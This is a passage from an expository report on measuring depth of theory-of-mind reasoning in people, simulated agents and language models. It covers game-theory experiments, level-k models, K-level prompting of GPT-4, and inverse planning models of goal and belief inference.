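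Correct moves can also mislead about how deeply someone reasons, because a player can find them just by comparing payoffs. The textbook method, backward induction, does this by starting from the last decision and working towards the first. In a related experiment with the marble game, Verbrugge and colleagues tracked people's eyes and found that they mostly started at the beginning. They followed the marble forward and went back when they saw that they might have passed a better outcome. The researchers read this as people imagining what each player would do in turn. That seems reasonable, but the order in which someone looks at trapdoors is only indirect evidence that she is thinking about her opponent's beliefs.

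### Fitting models to a whole sequence of moves

In a longer game, a single move is rarely enough to tell how deeply a player is reasoning. Researchers can instead model each depth of reasoning, calculate how probable each model makes the whole sequence of moves, and use Bayes' rule to compare the models.

Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, measured the depth of people's reasoning with a stag hunt, a game about whether to cooperate. Six people each played 40 rounds on a small maze with a computer partner. A player could catch one of two stationary rabbits alone for 10 points. The two hunters could catch a moving stag only by closing in from both sides, which gave each of them 20 points. Every move cost a point. One version of the partner went for the rabbits unless both hunters were already close to the stag, while another kept chasing the stag even when a rabbit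 was nearby.

In the model, each position in the maze has a value *v*, which is the total reward that a player can expect from there onwards. She tends to move towards higher values but not always. The probability that she moves to position *i* is proportional to

P₀(*i*) × e^(λ*v*(*i*))

P₀(*i*) is the probability of that move if she wandered at random, and is zero if a wall is in the way. The parameter λ (lambda) describes how reliably she picks the better move. Suppose she can move to one of two positions, worth 2 and 1, and would choose each equally often at random. With λ = 1, she chooses the better one 73% of the time, and with λ = 1.6, 83%. Yoshida and colleagues used λ = 1. The value that best fitted their players was 1.6, but they report that the difference hardly affected the conclusions about depth.

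A player's depth of reasoning affects her choices through *v*, because the value of a position depends on what she expects her partner to do. Being next to the stag, for example, is worth little if her partner is going to chase rabbits. A player who thinks her partner wanders without a goal heads for a rabbit unless he happens to be close to the stag. She is more willing to go after the stag if she thinks he has goals and takes hers into account.

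To score a model, the researchers multiply the probabilities it gave to all the player's moves, so small differences compound quickly. If one model gives each move a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, the evidence favours the first by about 6 to 1 after ten moves and by about 56,000 to 1 after sixty. The method can tell models apart only when they give the moves different probabilities. In a simulated version of the hunt, it needed about sixty moves to identify a player's strategy, because at first the same route led to both the stag and a rabbit.

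Yoshida and colleagues compared eight models in which a player always reasons at one depth with eight in which she estimates her partner's depth from his moves and plays one level above it. The adaptive models fitted better. In the best adaptive model, players allowed for partners of up to level 5, and so could play at level 6 themselves. Level 1 in the paper is a player who ignores her partner's goals, which this report calls zero order, so level 6 is fifth order. By this measure, ordinary people were capable of fifth-order theory of mind, although Hedden and Zhang's students struggled with second-order reasoning.

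The exact number deserves little weight. The most sophisticated computer partner played at level 5, so nobody needed to go beyond 6. In the simulated hunt, all levels from 4 upwards gave the positions almost the same values, which is the original design problem again. If the same holds in the real maze, researchers could tell from the data that people did more than ignore their partner, but could barely tell third-order from fifth-order reasoning.

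Yoshida and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection, that a person who cares about her partner's points would also chase the stag, without reasoning about what he thinks. Their results count somewhat against this, since a constant preference for cooperation should look like reasoning at a fixed depth, and fixed-depth models fitted worse. But none of the sixteen models described a player who goes for the stag if her partner did so last time and for a rabbit otherwise. Such a player would also adapt to each partner, without needing theory of mind.

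Researchers who studied matching pennies did include simple rules of this kind. In that game, two players choose heads or tails at the same time, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Theory of mind should be especially useful here, because each player gains only by outguessing the other. Many of the children and adults in the study appeared to use it, but the model comparison also often classified players as following a reactive strategy, which depends only on the previous round. The researchers concluded that people may not mainly use their theory of mind to compete.

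The two explanations can be very hard to tell apart. A player who wins when the coins match might reason that her opponent will repeat his choice after a win and switch after a loss. If she played heads and lost, he had tails and will play tails again, so she plays tails. If she played heads and won, he also had heads and will now switch to tails, so she plays tails. She therefore switches after every round. Someone who alternates between heads and tails without considering the opponent makes exactly the same moves, so no amount of data from this game would distinguish the two players.

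The depth of reasoning estimated from a fitted model depends on which alternative strategies the researchers included. If they left out simple rules that don't require theory of mind, they will wrongly attribute theory of mind to some people who follow those rules.

### Does a level belong to the person?

Georganas, Healy and Weber, in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether a person's level is stable across games by having the same people play games from two families. Levels were fairly consistent from game to game in one family but virtually uncorrelated in the other. In the second family, even the ranking of players changed, so the deepest reasoner in one game was not reliably the deepest in a similar one. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally did not correlate with levels in either family.

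A robot therefore could not use its owner's score from a few rounds of the guessing game to interpret her instructions. If levels do not carry over between similar games, they are unlikely to carry over from the guessing game to a request for a key. Part of the instability may come from measurement, since a level estimated from a few choices is noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. But measurement noise would also have to explain why levels were fairly consistent in one family of games and not in the other.

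People may also have good reasons to vary how deeply they reason. In a model by the economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta, a player thinks another step ahead when the stakes make it worth the effort, and her choice also depends on how far she expects her opponent to think. This would explain why the game theorist guesses like a beginner when playing beginners, and why higher levels appeared in a guessing game with a bigger prize. Under such a model, a level describes a person in a particular situation, so someone whose level changes between games is not necessarily being inconsistent.

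### Ability or belief

It is still unclear whether people stop early because they can't reason further or because they don't expect others to. Other tasks suggest that adults can reason further. Verbrugge and colleagues cite research in which typical adults often understood stories with up to four nested mental states, although similar adults have trouble with two in a game. But following a story that spells out who knows what is easier than working it out unaided, so the stories show only that people can hold such thoughts in mind.

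Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) used people's choices to try to answer the question in their title, *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* They start from common belief in rationality, a standard benchmark in game theory in which each player chooses what is best given her beliefs, believes that the others do the same, believes that they believe this of her, and so on without end. Real players depart from this benchmark, and the usual explanation is that nobody can keep track of so many nested beliefs. But a player may also depart from it because of what she knows about her opponent. For example, a lawyer who has faced the same colleague in many cases may be able to follow every nested belief and still doubt that the colleague is rational.

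Friedenberg and Kneeland distinguish between believing that another player is rational and believing that she is strategic. A strategic player has some method that depends on her payoffs, whether or not it is sensible. For instance, she might always choose an option that could pay 6 because 6 is her lucky number. Friedenberg and Kneeland did not ask people about their beliefs, because the question itself could make them reason more deeply, as the prompts in the marble and matrix games did.

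A two-player example shows how choices can reveal the difference. A man plays two games against the same woman. In both games his own payoffs are these:

| Her choice | He picks *a* | He picks *b* | He picks *c* | He picks *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| *b* | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| *c* | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| *d* | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Her options are also the same in both games but have different labels. The option that is always best for her is *a* in game 1 and *d* in game 2. The lucky-6 option is *c* in game 1 and *a* in game 2.

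If he is certain that she is rational, he expects her to choose *a* in game 1, so he chooses *b* for 16 points. In game 2 he expects *d*, so he chooses *a* for 18. If he thinks that her choice has nothing to do with her payoffs, the new labels don't change what he expects, so he makes the same choice in both games.

Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that she is rational and a 20% chance that she follows her lucky number. In game 1, *d* gives him an expected 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 points, more than the 13.2 he expects from *b*. In game 2, his best choice is still *a*, with an expected 16 points. He therefore plays *d* and then *a*, which shows that he has thought about how her payoffs affect her choices but is not certain she is rational. An inability to reason about her mind therefore cannot explain why he departs from the benchmark.

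The experiment extended this to a ring of four players, in which each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the previous player's. Every subject played all four roles in both games. At least 60% of subjects reasoned further about the other players' strategies than about their rationality. This estimate is deliberately low because, when a choice fitted several explanations, the researchers credited the subject with the most belief in rationality and the least strategic reasoning that could explain it.

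To test whether these subjects had just made mistakes, Friedenberg and Kneeland gave another group a version in which only the payoffs of the first player in the ring were different. Mistakes by the other three players should not depend on her payoffs, yet the overall pattern of choices changed, so mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Some of the 60% may still have made mistakes, so the figure is less secure than the words "at least" suggest. But subjects with a gap between the two kinds of reasoning earned more on average than subjects without one, which supports Friedenberg and Kneeland's case because careless players would be expected to earn less.

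The choices of the remaining 40% or so reveal no gap between their ability and the reasoning they used, but these subjects may also have been able to reason more deeply. For the majority, the experiment supports Crawford and colleagues, who suspected that people's expectations of others, rather than their ability, limit how deeply they reason. Those expectations also seem to follow a pattern. The choices of 88% of subjects fitted a model in which a player thinks others are probably rational but may instead follow a rule of thumb, such as choosing the option with the highest possible payoff or the best worst case.

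Which explanation is right affects how a principal will instruct a robot over time. If she asks for both keys because she cannot think about what the robot will work out for itself, she will keep asking for both. If she asks because she doubts that it will notice the yellow door, she may stop once it has brought the second key unasked a few times.

### A model of first responses

Levels may shift with practice, stakes and opponents, but Crawford and colleagues defend level-k as a model of how people respond to a situation that is new to them. When players have enough experience with similar games, they learn what others do, and both theory and experiments suggest that their choices tend to converge on an equilibrium. They can reach it without thinking about anyone's reasoning. Without such experience, they must rely on thinking alone. The thinking needed to reach an equilibrium is often too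 complicated for people to plausibly do, so they do something simpler, which level-k is meant to describe.

Crawford and colleagues mention truck signs that read "If you can't see my mirrors, I can't see you", which would be unnecessary if drivers worked out the trucker's view for themselves.

On this defence, the model describes how people reason when a game is new to them, so much of the evidence that levels change does not count against it. Hedden and Zhang's students mostly made the shallow prediction in their first few games, then came to reason more deeply over dozens of games with feedback. The results of Georganas and colleagues are a stronger objection. If a person's level in one unfamiliar game barely predicts her level in the next, the model can still describe how a population is likely to respond, but it gives little basis for predicting an individual.

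When a robot gets its first request from a new principal, the situation is much like a player's first response in a game, since the robot and the principal have no history with each other. The robot could start by assigning a probability to each depth of reasoning in the range found across many people. After that, the way she words her requests in the robot's own kitchen is better evidence of her depth than a level measured in a game. For example, the robot can note whether she still mentions the yellow key after it has twice brought it unasked.

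## Artificial players in competitive games

An experimenter can set a simulated player's depth of reasoning in advance, instead of inferring it from the player's choices, and measure how much that depth helps. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij did this by having programs with different orders of theory of mind play each other over many rounds.

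### How the agents choose a move

A zero-order agent predicts its opponent's next move from past moves alone. If the opponent has mostly played paper in rock-paper-scissors, the agent predicts paper again and plays scissors. It cannot represent that the opponent wants to win.

A first-order agent predicts its opponent's move by working out what it would do in the opponent's place. If the agent has mostly played paper, then in the opponent's place it would expect more paper and answer with scissors. It therefore predicts scissors and plays rock.

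A second-order agent considers that its opponent may be reasoning about it in this way. If the opponent has mostly played paper, the agent infers that the opponent expects scissors and will play rock, so the agent plays paper. Each higher order adds another layer of this reasoning. On the level-k scale, the zero-order agent is a level-1 player.

The agents don't know how deeply their opponents reason, so each one keeps the predictions of all the orders it can manage and learns how far to trust each. Its confidence in an order starts at 0 and can rise to 1. After every round, with a learning speed λ between 0 and 1, the confidence *c* becomes

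(1 − λ) × *c* + λ if that order predicted the opponent's move correctly, and

(1 − λ) × *c* if it did not.

The one exception is that second and higher orders of theory of mind gain nothing from a correct prediction if a lower order made the same one. This keeps the agent from attributing deeper reasoning to its opponent than the evidence requires.

Beliefs about moves change by the same rule. The probability of the move just played rises towards 1, and the probabilities of the other moves fall. The higher λ is, the less earlier moves influence these beliefs.

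### Three rounds by hand

Suppose a first-order agent plays a zero-order opponent, and both have a learning speed of 0.5. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. De Weerd and colleagues start their agents with random beliefs, but the starting beliefs in this example are invented.

In round 1, the agent expects its opponent to play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so its expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The agent plays paper because the expected payoff is lower for rock (0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1) and scissors (0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2).

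The agent also believes that the opponent expects it to play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1. Given those expectations, the opponent's best move would be paper. The agent has no confidence in this first-order prediction yet, so the prediction doesn't affect its choice. The opponent happens to expect rock and plays paper. The round is a draw, but the prediction was right, so the agent's confidence in first-order reasoning rises to 0.5.

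In round 2, the opponent's record again makes paper its most likely move (rock 0.25, paper 0.65, scissors 0.1), and an agent that looked only at this record would play scissors. But the first-order agent has just played paper itself and predicts that the opponent will answer with scissors. It weights the two predictions equally, which gives probabilities of 0.125 for rock, 0.325 for paper and 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 for scissors. Playing rock then has an expected payoff of 0.225 and playing scissors 0.2, so the agent plays rock and beats the opponent's scissors.

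By round 3 the agent's confidence is 0.75. It has just played rock, so it predicts paper, plays scissors and wins again.

| Round | Confidence in first-order reasoning | Best move on the opponent's record alone | First-order prediction | Agent plays | Opponent plays | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Paper | Paper | Paper | Paper | Draw |
| 2 | 0.5 | Scissors | Scissors | Rock | Scissors | Win |
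| 3 | 0.75 | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Paper | Win |

Without theory of mind, the agent would have drawn round 2, and its record of the opponent would have led it to the losing move in round 3. A second-order opponent could have won round 3 by foreseeing the agent's scissors and playing rock.

### Results in four games

De Weerd and colleagues used ordinary rock-paper-scissors and three other games. Elemental rock-paper-scissors has five moves, each of which beats one other move and loses to another. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each of five moves beats two others and loses to two. In Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids a different one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round.

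Limited Bidding looks quite different from rock-paper-scissors, but with only three tokens, the choice of opening token has the same structure. A player who opens with 1 against 3 loses that round but holds the stronger tokens afterwards, and comes out half a point ahead on average if both then play at random. Opening with 2 beats 1 by the same margin, and 3 beats 2.

In all four games, a player who picks at random averages zero whatever the other does. Predicting the opponent can therefore help only if the opponent's play has a pattern. The researchers matched each agent with an opponent one order below it and varied the learning speeds of both.

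| Game | First order against zero | Second against first | Third against second | Fourth against third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Wins, by slightly less | Small gain, with losses to some slow learners | The faster learner wins |
| Elemental version | Wins, by slightly less than in the ordinary game | Wins, by slightly less than in the ordinary game | Small gain | The faster learner wins |
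| Lizard-Spock version | Usually wins, by less | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.7 | Does poorly against fast learners | Mostly the faster learner wins |
| Limited Bidding | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.08 | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.12 | Barely any gain | No gain |

In Limited Bidding, where scores range from −1 to 1, the second-order agent scored an average of 0.13 lower than the first-order agent. The third-order agent scored above 0.1 only against an opponent that never learned.

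Higher-order agents also keep a separate table of beliefs for each order, so they might win only because they use more memory. In *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, an earlier study of Limited Bidding, De Weerd and Verheij tested this with additional simulations and concluded that memory does not fully explain the advantage.

### Why more depth adds less

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so a third-order prediction must match one that a lower order could also make. De Weerd and colleagues introduced the five-move elemental game to test whether this overlap limited the third-order agent's advantage. The agent did better there against opponents that never learned, but its margin over ordinary second-order opponents stayed small, so a shortage of moves is not the main reason for the limited advantage.

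A better explanation is that opponents that reason more deeply are harder to predict. A zero-order opponent always responds to the moves it has seen, whereas a second-order opponent switches between three ways of playing as its confidence changes. By the time an agent has worked out one of them, the opponent may be using another. The lizard-Spock game supports this explanation. In that game, a zero-order opponent that remembers only the last round has two equally good replies and picks one at random. The first-order agent predicts only one of them, so it is wrong about half the time and its advantage shrinks.

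Higher orders of theory of mind also have no new information to work with, since every order uses only the opponent's moves and the agent's own. De Weerd and colleagues note that an agent's second-order beliefs come to resemble its zero-order beliefs as play goes on. A third-order agent adds another step of reasoning about the same moves, and at each step it assumes that the opponent learns at the same speed as it does.

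The advantage would disappear if players reasoned without limit and knew this about each other, because they would all play at random and score zero on average.

The simulations favour theory of mind in one respect, because every opponent uses the kind of procedure that the agent attributes to it. People may not, so the gains against them could be smaller. But second-order reasoning helped in all four games, so the difficulty people have with it does not mean that it is useless.

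### Asking a language model to think one level further

Language models learn to continue text and have no built-in order of theory of mind. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used an external program to set the order for GPT-4. At K = 1, GPT-4 received the game and its history and chose a move. At K = 2, the program first asked GPT-4 to predict each opponent's move in a separate session, then asked it to choose a move given those predictions. At K = 3, each simulated opponent first had to simulate all of its own opponents. With five players, each move takes 1 query at K = 1, 5 at K = 2 and 21 at K = 3.

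The main test was a guessing game in which five players each picked a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 0.8 times the average won. One player used the method under test, and the other four all used the same rival method. Each pairing of methods was tested over ten games of ten rounds. In a second game, an auction, players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought.

| Method and game | Against four directly prompted players | Against four K = 2 players |
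|---|---|---|
| K = 2, share of guessing rounds won | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| K = 3, share of guessing rounds won | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| K = 2, average days survived | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| K = 3, average days survived | 9.4 | 8.3 |

Zhang, Mao and colleagues concluded that thinking one level beyond the opponent helps, and that two levels may be too many. The first conclusion is well supported. A directly prompted player among four others like it won 0.43 of the rounds, and using K = 2 nearly doubled that share. With five equal players and a single winner, the share would be 0.2, so the researchers presumably counted ties as wins. Instructing GPT-4 to predict its opponents before choosing helped less. Averaged over all rival methods, players given that instruction won 0.40 of the rounds, while K = 2 players won 0.65.

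The evidence that two levels can hurt is weak. Each figure comes from only 100 rounds, so a gap between 0.82 and 0.77 could easily be chance. The opening guesses do not show any harm either. Directly prompted players opened at about 47 on average, K = 2 players at 38 and K = 3 players at 33. One K = 2 player among four direct ones makes the target about 36, and one K = 3 player makes it about 35.5. Both players' guesses are much closer to the target than the direct players' guesses, so thinking too far ahead could hurt the K = 3 player only in later rounds, once the other guesses had come down.

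The researchers also converted opening guesses into a measure of reasoning depth. GPT-4's depth rose from 0.25 with direct prompting to 1.89 at K = 3, close to the 1.91 of newspaper readers in an earlier experiment. However, the readers had played a different game, the two-thirds game, and people's levels do not carry over reliably even between similar games.

### What changes in negotiation

All four of the simulated agents' games are zero-sum, and both sides know the payoffs. In a negotiation, by contrast, both sides can gain from a deal, and neither knows exactly what the other wants. To predict the other side's next offer, a negotiator first has to work out that side's preferences, which nobody needs to do in rock-paper-scissors. An offer also reveals something about the person who makes it. Playing at random is no longer safe, because a negotiator who does so can miss a deal that both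 sides would have liked.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues tested K = 2 in a negotiation of this kind, in which two GPT-4 players divided peppers, cherries and strawberries and each kept its valuation private. K = 2 won 71% of games against direct prompting. Its average win rate against all rival methods was 59%, compared with 54% for a standard instruction to reason step by step. The advantage was much smaller than in the guessing game, perhaps because a simulated opponent is less useful when the simulator has to guess what the opponent values.

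In the negotiations, a player won by getting more value than the other, so a deal that was excellent for both counted as a loss for whoever got slightly less. This scoring therefore cannot show whether deeper reasoning led to better agreements. On a set of open-ended social conversations, K = 2 raised the overall score of LLaMA 3.1 70B from 2.98 to 3.52, but the gain for GPT-4o, from 3.51 to 3.59, was not statistically significant.

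### From a level-2 choice to reasoning about the opponent

Suppose a language model guesses 22 in the two-thirds game, as a level-2 player would. We can conclude that the model has reasoned about the other players only if two further premises hold.

The model may have worked out its guess from the game itself, or it may have recalled a number that appeared with games of this type in its training text. A player who works out her choice should change it when the rules or the other players' behaviour give her a reason to.

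The other premise is that no simpler calculation, such as continuing the series of past winning numbers, would lead to the same choices.

The K-level experiments show that simulating opponents helps a model win. They test neither premise, because the program forced GPT-4 to run the simulations. They therefore don't show whether a model does this unprompted. Two papers from 2026 examine one premise each.

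### Do language models keep a fixed level?

The working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests whether models work out their choices and revise them. Teo used six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and varied the settings for randomness, numerical precision, training and wording to create 360 versions.

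In a one-shot game of guessing two-thirds of the average, models of each size mostly guessed one or two numbers, while human guesses spread widely around a mean of 36.7. Guesses mostly fell as models grew, which Teo interprets as deeper reasoning. The largest model was an exception, guessing 44.44 at every randomness setting. That guess is about level 0.3 if a player starts from the usual 50, but two steps of reasoning if the player starts from 100, since 100 × (2/3)² is 44.44.

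The model with 3 billion parameters gives a stronger reason not to infer a player's level from its guess. It guessed about 0.9 when its parameters were stored with 4 bits each, 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16. By the usual formula, the first guess is close to level 10 and the other two are below level 1. Changing how coarsely the parameters are rounded has no obvious connection with how deeply a model thinks about other players.

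Players guessed only once in this game, so it cannot show whether a model keeps its level. Teo's evidence for that comes from a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens in every one of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a contributor gets back less than half of what she puts in, but the group gains. People in the comparison data started by contributing about half their tokens, then gave 0.91 fewer with each round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Only a few of the 360 versions showed any decline, all of them with 3 billion parameters.

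Teo also told models what the other players would contribute and asked for a response. The largest model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, about as much as people do. It also gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, it contributed its usual amount in all but one setting, although the other players could no longer reward its generosity. Teo concludes that models retrieve a contribution level that fits the type of game and then keep to it.

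The last-round result is good evidence that these models did not reason through the end of the game. The steady contributions are weaker evidence. If four copies of the same model all start at 10 tokens, they may well stay near 10, because none of them gives the others a reason to change. Human groups often include someone who gives little, and the others cut back in response. Mixing a model with players who give little would be a fairer test.

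Treating the contributions as a level of reasoning is also a problem, because in a single round a selfish player at any level from 1 upwards would keep every token. Teo's experiment may show a fixed habit of cooperation rather than a fixed depth of reasoning.

The finding probably doesn't apply to stronger models. Teo cites a benchmark in which other, larger models did stop cooperating in the last round of a finite game, and suggests that this ability appears above 32 billion parameters.

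### Recursion or extrapolation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, test the premise that nothing simpler explains the choices. They had 50 copies of a model decide in each of six rounds whether to join a project. An agent that joins receives

θ + β*N* − *p*

where θ is the agent's private value for the project (from 0 to 49), *N* is the number who join, *p* is the price in that round, and β sets how much each participant benefits the others. An agent that stays out receives nothing.

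Suppose β is 0.75, the price is 42.49 and the private values are the whole numbers from 0 to 49. In equilibrium, the 30 agents with values of 20 or more join. The agent with a value of 20 then receives 20 + 0.75 × 30 − 42.49 = 0.01, just enough to make joining worthwhile. If it expected only 20 participants, it would expect to lose 7.49 and stay out. Its decision therefore depends on what it expects the other agents to do, and their decisions depend on their own expectations about others.

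The equilibrium depends only on the current price, so the order of earlier prices should not matter to a player who works out the equilibrium. An agent that continues past trends should do well when prices rise or fall steadily and badly when they jump around. Liu and colleagues presented the same six prices in four orders, showed agents up to six earlier rounds, and measured the typical gap between the number of agents who joined and the equilibrium number.

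The results for GPT-5 were as follows, with 0 meaning a perfect match:

| Order of prices | β = 0.25, no history | β = 0.25, three rounds of history | β = 0.75, three rounds of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Jumping, from the extremes to the middle | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Jumping, from the middle to the extremes | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

When agents saw isolated prices with no sequence, the gap was 6.7 at β = 0.25 and 14.0 at β = 0.75. The weaker model, Qwen3-Plus, had larger gaps in most conditions but showed broadly similar patterns.

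Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of history mostly disappears when the trend is broken, which suggests that the benefit comes from extrapolation. Their results support this for only one of the two orders in which prices jumped. When prices moved from the extremes to the middle, GPT-5 did no better with three rounds of history than with isolated prices. But when prices moved from the middle to the extremes, history reduced the gap from 17.2 to 3.3 at β = 0.25, even though there was no steady trend to extrapolate.

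The column without history is also puzzling, because the gap ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 even though an agent that sees no earlier rounds cannot know the order of the prices. According to the description of the procedure, each round's announcement typically includes the previous round's result. If agents in this condition saw that result, they had some history, which makes the comparison with longer histories harder to interpret.

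A more basic difficulty is that a good reasoner may benefit from using history. The equilibrium is the right choice only if the other 49 agents also play it, and GPT-5 without history did not, particularly at β = 0.75. An agent that noticed this could use earlier rounds to learn how many agents actually join. GPT-5's choices depended on the order of past prices, which rules out pure equilibrium reasoning, but it may still have reasoned about the other agents while also learning from what they had done.

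OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and later models may behave differently. Experimenters can reuse the design with any of them, and the comparison would be cleaner if scripted players filled the other 49 places. The experimenter could then calculate the best response to those players and score the model against that instead of the equilibrium.

A similar test would work for the robot at the red door. After several rounds in which the principal asked for the red key but also needed the yellow one, a robot may bring both out of habit. If the next map has a yellow key but no yellow door, a robot that considers what she is trying to reach will leave the yellow key where it is.

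## Inferring a goal from what a person does

When a person wants one of several gems, each step she takes is evidence of which one, even before she speaks. If she walks past an open corridor that leads to the yellow gem, she probably wants a different one. Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. For each possible goal, the observer estimates how likely her moves would be if she wanted that goal and acted roughly rationally, then favours the goals that make those moves more likely.

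### From one step to a probability

If the observer assumed that a person always takes the cheapest route, a single step in the wrong direction would rule out her true goal for good. Most models therefore treat her as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses cheaper actions more often but not always. If her goal is *g*, the probability that she takes action *a* is

P(*a* | *g*) = e^(−β*C*(*a*, *g*)) / Σ e^(−β*C*(*a′*, *g*))

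*C*(*a*, *g*) is the cost of taking action *a* and then following the lowest-cost route to goal *g*. The sum runs over every action *a′* available to her. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the lower-cost action, like λ in Yoshida and colleagues' stag hunt. At β = 0 she moves at random, and at a very high β she almost never strays from the lowest-cost route.

Suppose a person at a junction can step left or right at equal cost, and she steps left. A step to the left leaves a remaining cost of 4 if her goal is A and 6 if it is B. A step to the right would have left 6 for A and 4 for B.

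With β = 1, a person who wants A steps left with probability e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)) = 0.88, and a person who wants B does so with probability 0.12. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives A a posterior of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. With β = 0.2, the likelihoods are 0.60 and 0.40, so the posterior for A falls to 0.60.

So the same step can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how rational the observer assumes she is. The gap widens as steps accumulate. After three steps that each favour A by the same margin, the posterior is 0.998 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 0.2. If her true β is 0.2 and the robot assumes 1, its posterior implies an error in about one in 400 such cases, but the actual rate is nearly one in four, because the robot treats careless steps as strong evidence of her goal. A robot that assumes too little rationality stays unsure even after her route has made the goal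 plain.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They told the volunteers that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation paused partway so that the volunteers could rate how likely each goal was.

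The researchers compared four models that explain detours differently. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal, so any detour is due to chance. In the second, it may change its goal along the way. In the third, it may make one stop before its final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that ignores the earlier route and picks whichever goal the latest move points towards. In a second experiment, the volunteers judged the alien's goal at an earlier point on a path they had already seen. In a third, they watched an alien make one or more trips and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with the volunteers' average judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement.

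| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model because the latest move points to the goal on most paths. A few paths on which the two disagree provide better evidence. In some mazes, the gap offered a shortcut to B, but the alien went around the wall anyway. Its next moves fit A and B equally well, yet the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely, apparently because an alien that wanted B would have used the gap. The planning models reproduce this judgment, but the rule of thumb, which doesn't take the gap into account, rates the two goals about equally.

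No single model matched the volunteers' judgments best in all three experiments, so the results support inverse planning in general more than any one account of what goals are like. In each experiment, the best-matching model also gave the observed paths the highest probability. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains what they are watching.

The fitted values of β deserve some suspicion because they depend on the model. In the first experiment, with the same paths and volunteers, the fixed-goal model matched people best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. The fixed-goal model can account for a detour only as carelessness by the alien, which lowers β. A low β may therefore mean that a person is unreliable, or that the model leaves out something she was doing on purpose.

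The experiments were also small, with 16, 16 and 23 volunteers from MIT's subject pool. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so the correlations measure how closely a model agrees with the volunteers, not whether either is right about a real person's goal.

### When the person is wrong about the world

The 2009 models assume that the alien knows the whole maze. A robot built on them would misread a principal who walks to the table for a key, unaware that it is now in the drawer. To understand her actions, the robot would have to infer her beliefs along with her goal, as an interactive POMDP does.

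Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) proposed a model of this joint inference in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested it more fully in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be around the corner, although no Mexican truck appears.

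The model reaches the same conclusion by testing combinations of a desire and a starting belief. For each combination, it works out what the student can see from each position, how that changes his beliefs, and where he would then walk. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. That leaves the combination in which he likes Mexican food best and starts with a false belief about where to find it.

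Across 73 such scenes, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's judgments of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with their judgments of what he had believed. In a version where he knew where every truck was, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. In a version where walking took no effort, they were 0.75 and 0.10. Effort matters because an observer can learn something from a detour only if the person would rather have avoided it.

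A formula that converted the direction of movement straight into ratings, with no reasoning about minds, did about as well as the model on beliefs (0.77), which counts against the model, though it did worse on desires (0.62). The researchers had fitted the formula's ten weights to the ratings. In a second experiment, people could not see the food carts and had to work out their positions from how someone else searched for them. The full model scored 0.91, while the formula scored 0.61 even with 48 fitted weights. The second experiment is stronger evidence that people reason about what the other person saw and wanted, because the task didn't mention beliefs.

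The researchers left out five of the original 78 scenes because no rational person would have behaved as the student did in them. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how people interpret mistakes.

### Planning no further than the person does

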